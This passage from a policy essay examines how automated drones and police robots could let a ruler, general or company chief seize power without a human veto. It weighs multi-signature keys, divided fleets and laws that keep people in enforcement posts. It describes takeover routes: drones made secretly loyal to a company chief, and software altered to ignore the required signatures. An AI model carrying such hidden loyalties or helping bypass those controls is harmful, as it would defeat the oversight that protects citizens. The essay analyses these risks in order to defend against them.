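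Soldiers and officials are also unelected, so a society that wants them to have a veto accepts some unelected power. But for a battalion to refuse an order, hundreds of people who live in the country and answer to its courts must each decide to refuse. One executive or a small team of engineers can decide for every copy of an automated system at once. They might refuse to help a president massacre protesters, but they might also refuse to defend a government that planned to break up their company.

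In Anthropic's case, the objection is weaker because the government had alternatives. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," Lin wrote in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A company that declines a job and can't stop anyone else from doing it has little power over an elected government or a tyrant. A supplier that is hard enough to replace to stop a tyrant could also stop an elected government. Letting machines and suppliers refuse only a short list of acts, which a legislature has debated and published, would reduce this problem, but a ruler who controls the legislature could shorten the list.

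### Divided control

Forethought proposes using several suppliers and limiting how many systems one person commands, both of which would divide control. A legislature or court could also hold a key needed to authorize the systems' use. Drones could be designed to accept an order to use force inside the country only if several officials had digitally signed it.

Suppose five keys are held by the president, the leaders of the two largest parties, the chief justice and an ombudsman. If the president wants to misuse the drones, each of the others has a 30% chance of helping him. In a real emergency, each has a 90% chance of signing. These figures are invented, and the key holders are assumed to decide independently.

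| Signatures required, including the president's | Chance that a misuse succeeds | Chance that the drones stay grounded in a genuine emergency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 5% |

Requiring a fourth signature makes misuse much harder, but the drones would not take off in one genuine emergency out of twenty. If the president's party controls parliament and appoints the judges, the key holders don't decide independently and most of the protection disappears.

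Locks on weapons can restrain subordinates without restraining the leader who commands them. American nuclear weapons have had electronic locks since the 1960s, so a rogue commander can't fire one without a code. The president can still order a launch alone, because the locks were not designed to stop him.

Technicians could also install software that ignores the missing signatures, perhaps within days if they were willing. The keys therefore work only as long as the technicians refuse to do this, so the arrangement still depends on a small group of people who can block it. An outside body could make such a change harder by approving each version of the software, provided that the machines can run only approved versions.

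Splitting the drone fleet among commanders and suppliers restrains a general or a company chief more directly. A chief who made his firm's drones secretly loyal to him would control only that firm's share. But the split works only if the other commanders oppose him.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that he can't remove all of them alone and may never consider a coup unless he sees a clear opportunity. It also suggests that powerful people should want the safeguards, because none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. This argument is most persuasive before anyone has a large lead, because a president who already controls the machines knows that the safeguards would restrain him.

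### Keeping people in the job

The remaining option is to preserve the human veto by law. A legislature could reserve some tasks for people, such as using force within the country, and protect those who refuse to carry them out. Existing rules that require a human decision don't preserve the veto, because they are meant to improve accuracy and a government can satisfy most of them with a few willing reviewers.

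Human soldiers have stopped generals as well as rulers. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President Charles de Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, and many conscripts who heard it on their transistor radios refused to follow the plotters. The coup collapsed within days. If the generals had commanded an automated force that accepted their codes, they might have succeeded.

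The law protects refusal in a few places. In 2003 Florian Pfaff, a German army major, refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2005 that his freedom of conscience protected him. His case is a useful precedent because he was a technician, and a technician's refusal may matter more than an infantryman's once machines do most of the enforcing.

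A law that sets a minimum number of human posts isn't enough on its own. If a police force owns enough robots to fill every post, the ruler can send the officers home. The law would also have to limit the number of machines, and the officers would have to do real work often enough to keep their skills. A ruler who wanted to escape such a law would have to repeal or break it, buy more machines and train people to run them. This would take months and be hard to hide, so opponents would have more time to respond than if the ruler only had to retrain a model.

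Keeping human officers is expensive. In the earlier illustration, patrol robots for a force of 10,000 cost about $225 million a year, and the officers they replaced cost $655 million. Keeping officers in half of the patrol posts would cost about $440 million a year, almost twice as much as full automation. Human discretion would also bring its usual drawbacks, including bribery and favouritism.

The objection is much stronger in war. An army whose officers check every target for half an hour may lose to one that takes 20 seconds, and a defeated country loses its safeguards. But a rival state gains nothing when a country keeps human riot police. A government could therefore let machines shoot down missiles and drones automatically, as American policy already allows, and require people for any force used against its own citizens. An army could still turn its drones on its own capital, so the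 limits would have to cover military systems as well as police ones.

West Germany accepted a military disadvantage for a similar political purpose. When it rebuilt its army in the 1950s, it chose conscription, partly to keep the army from again becoming a state within the state. This safeguard lasted more than fifty years, until parliament suspended conscription in 2011, mainly to save money and create a more professional force.
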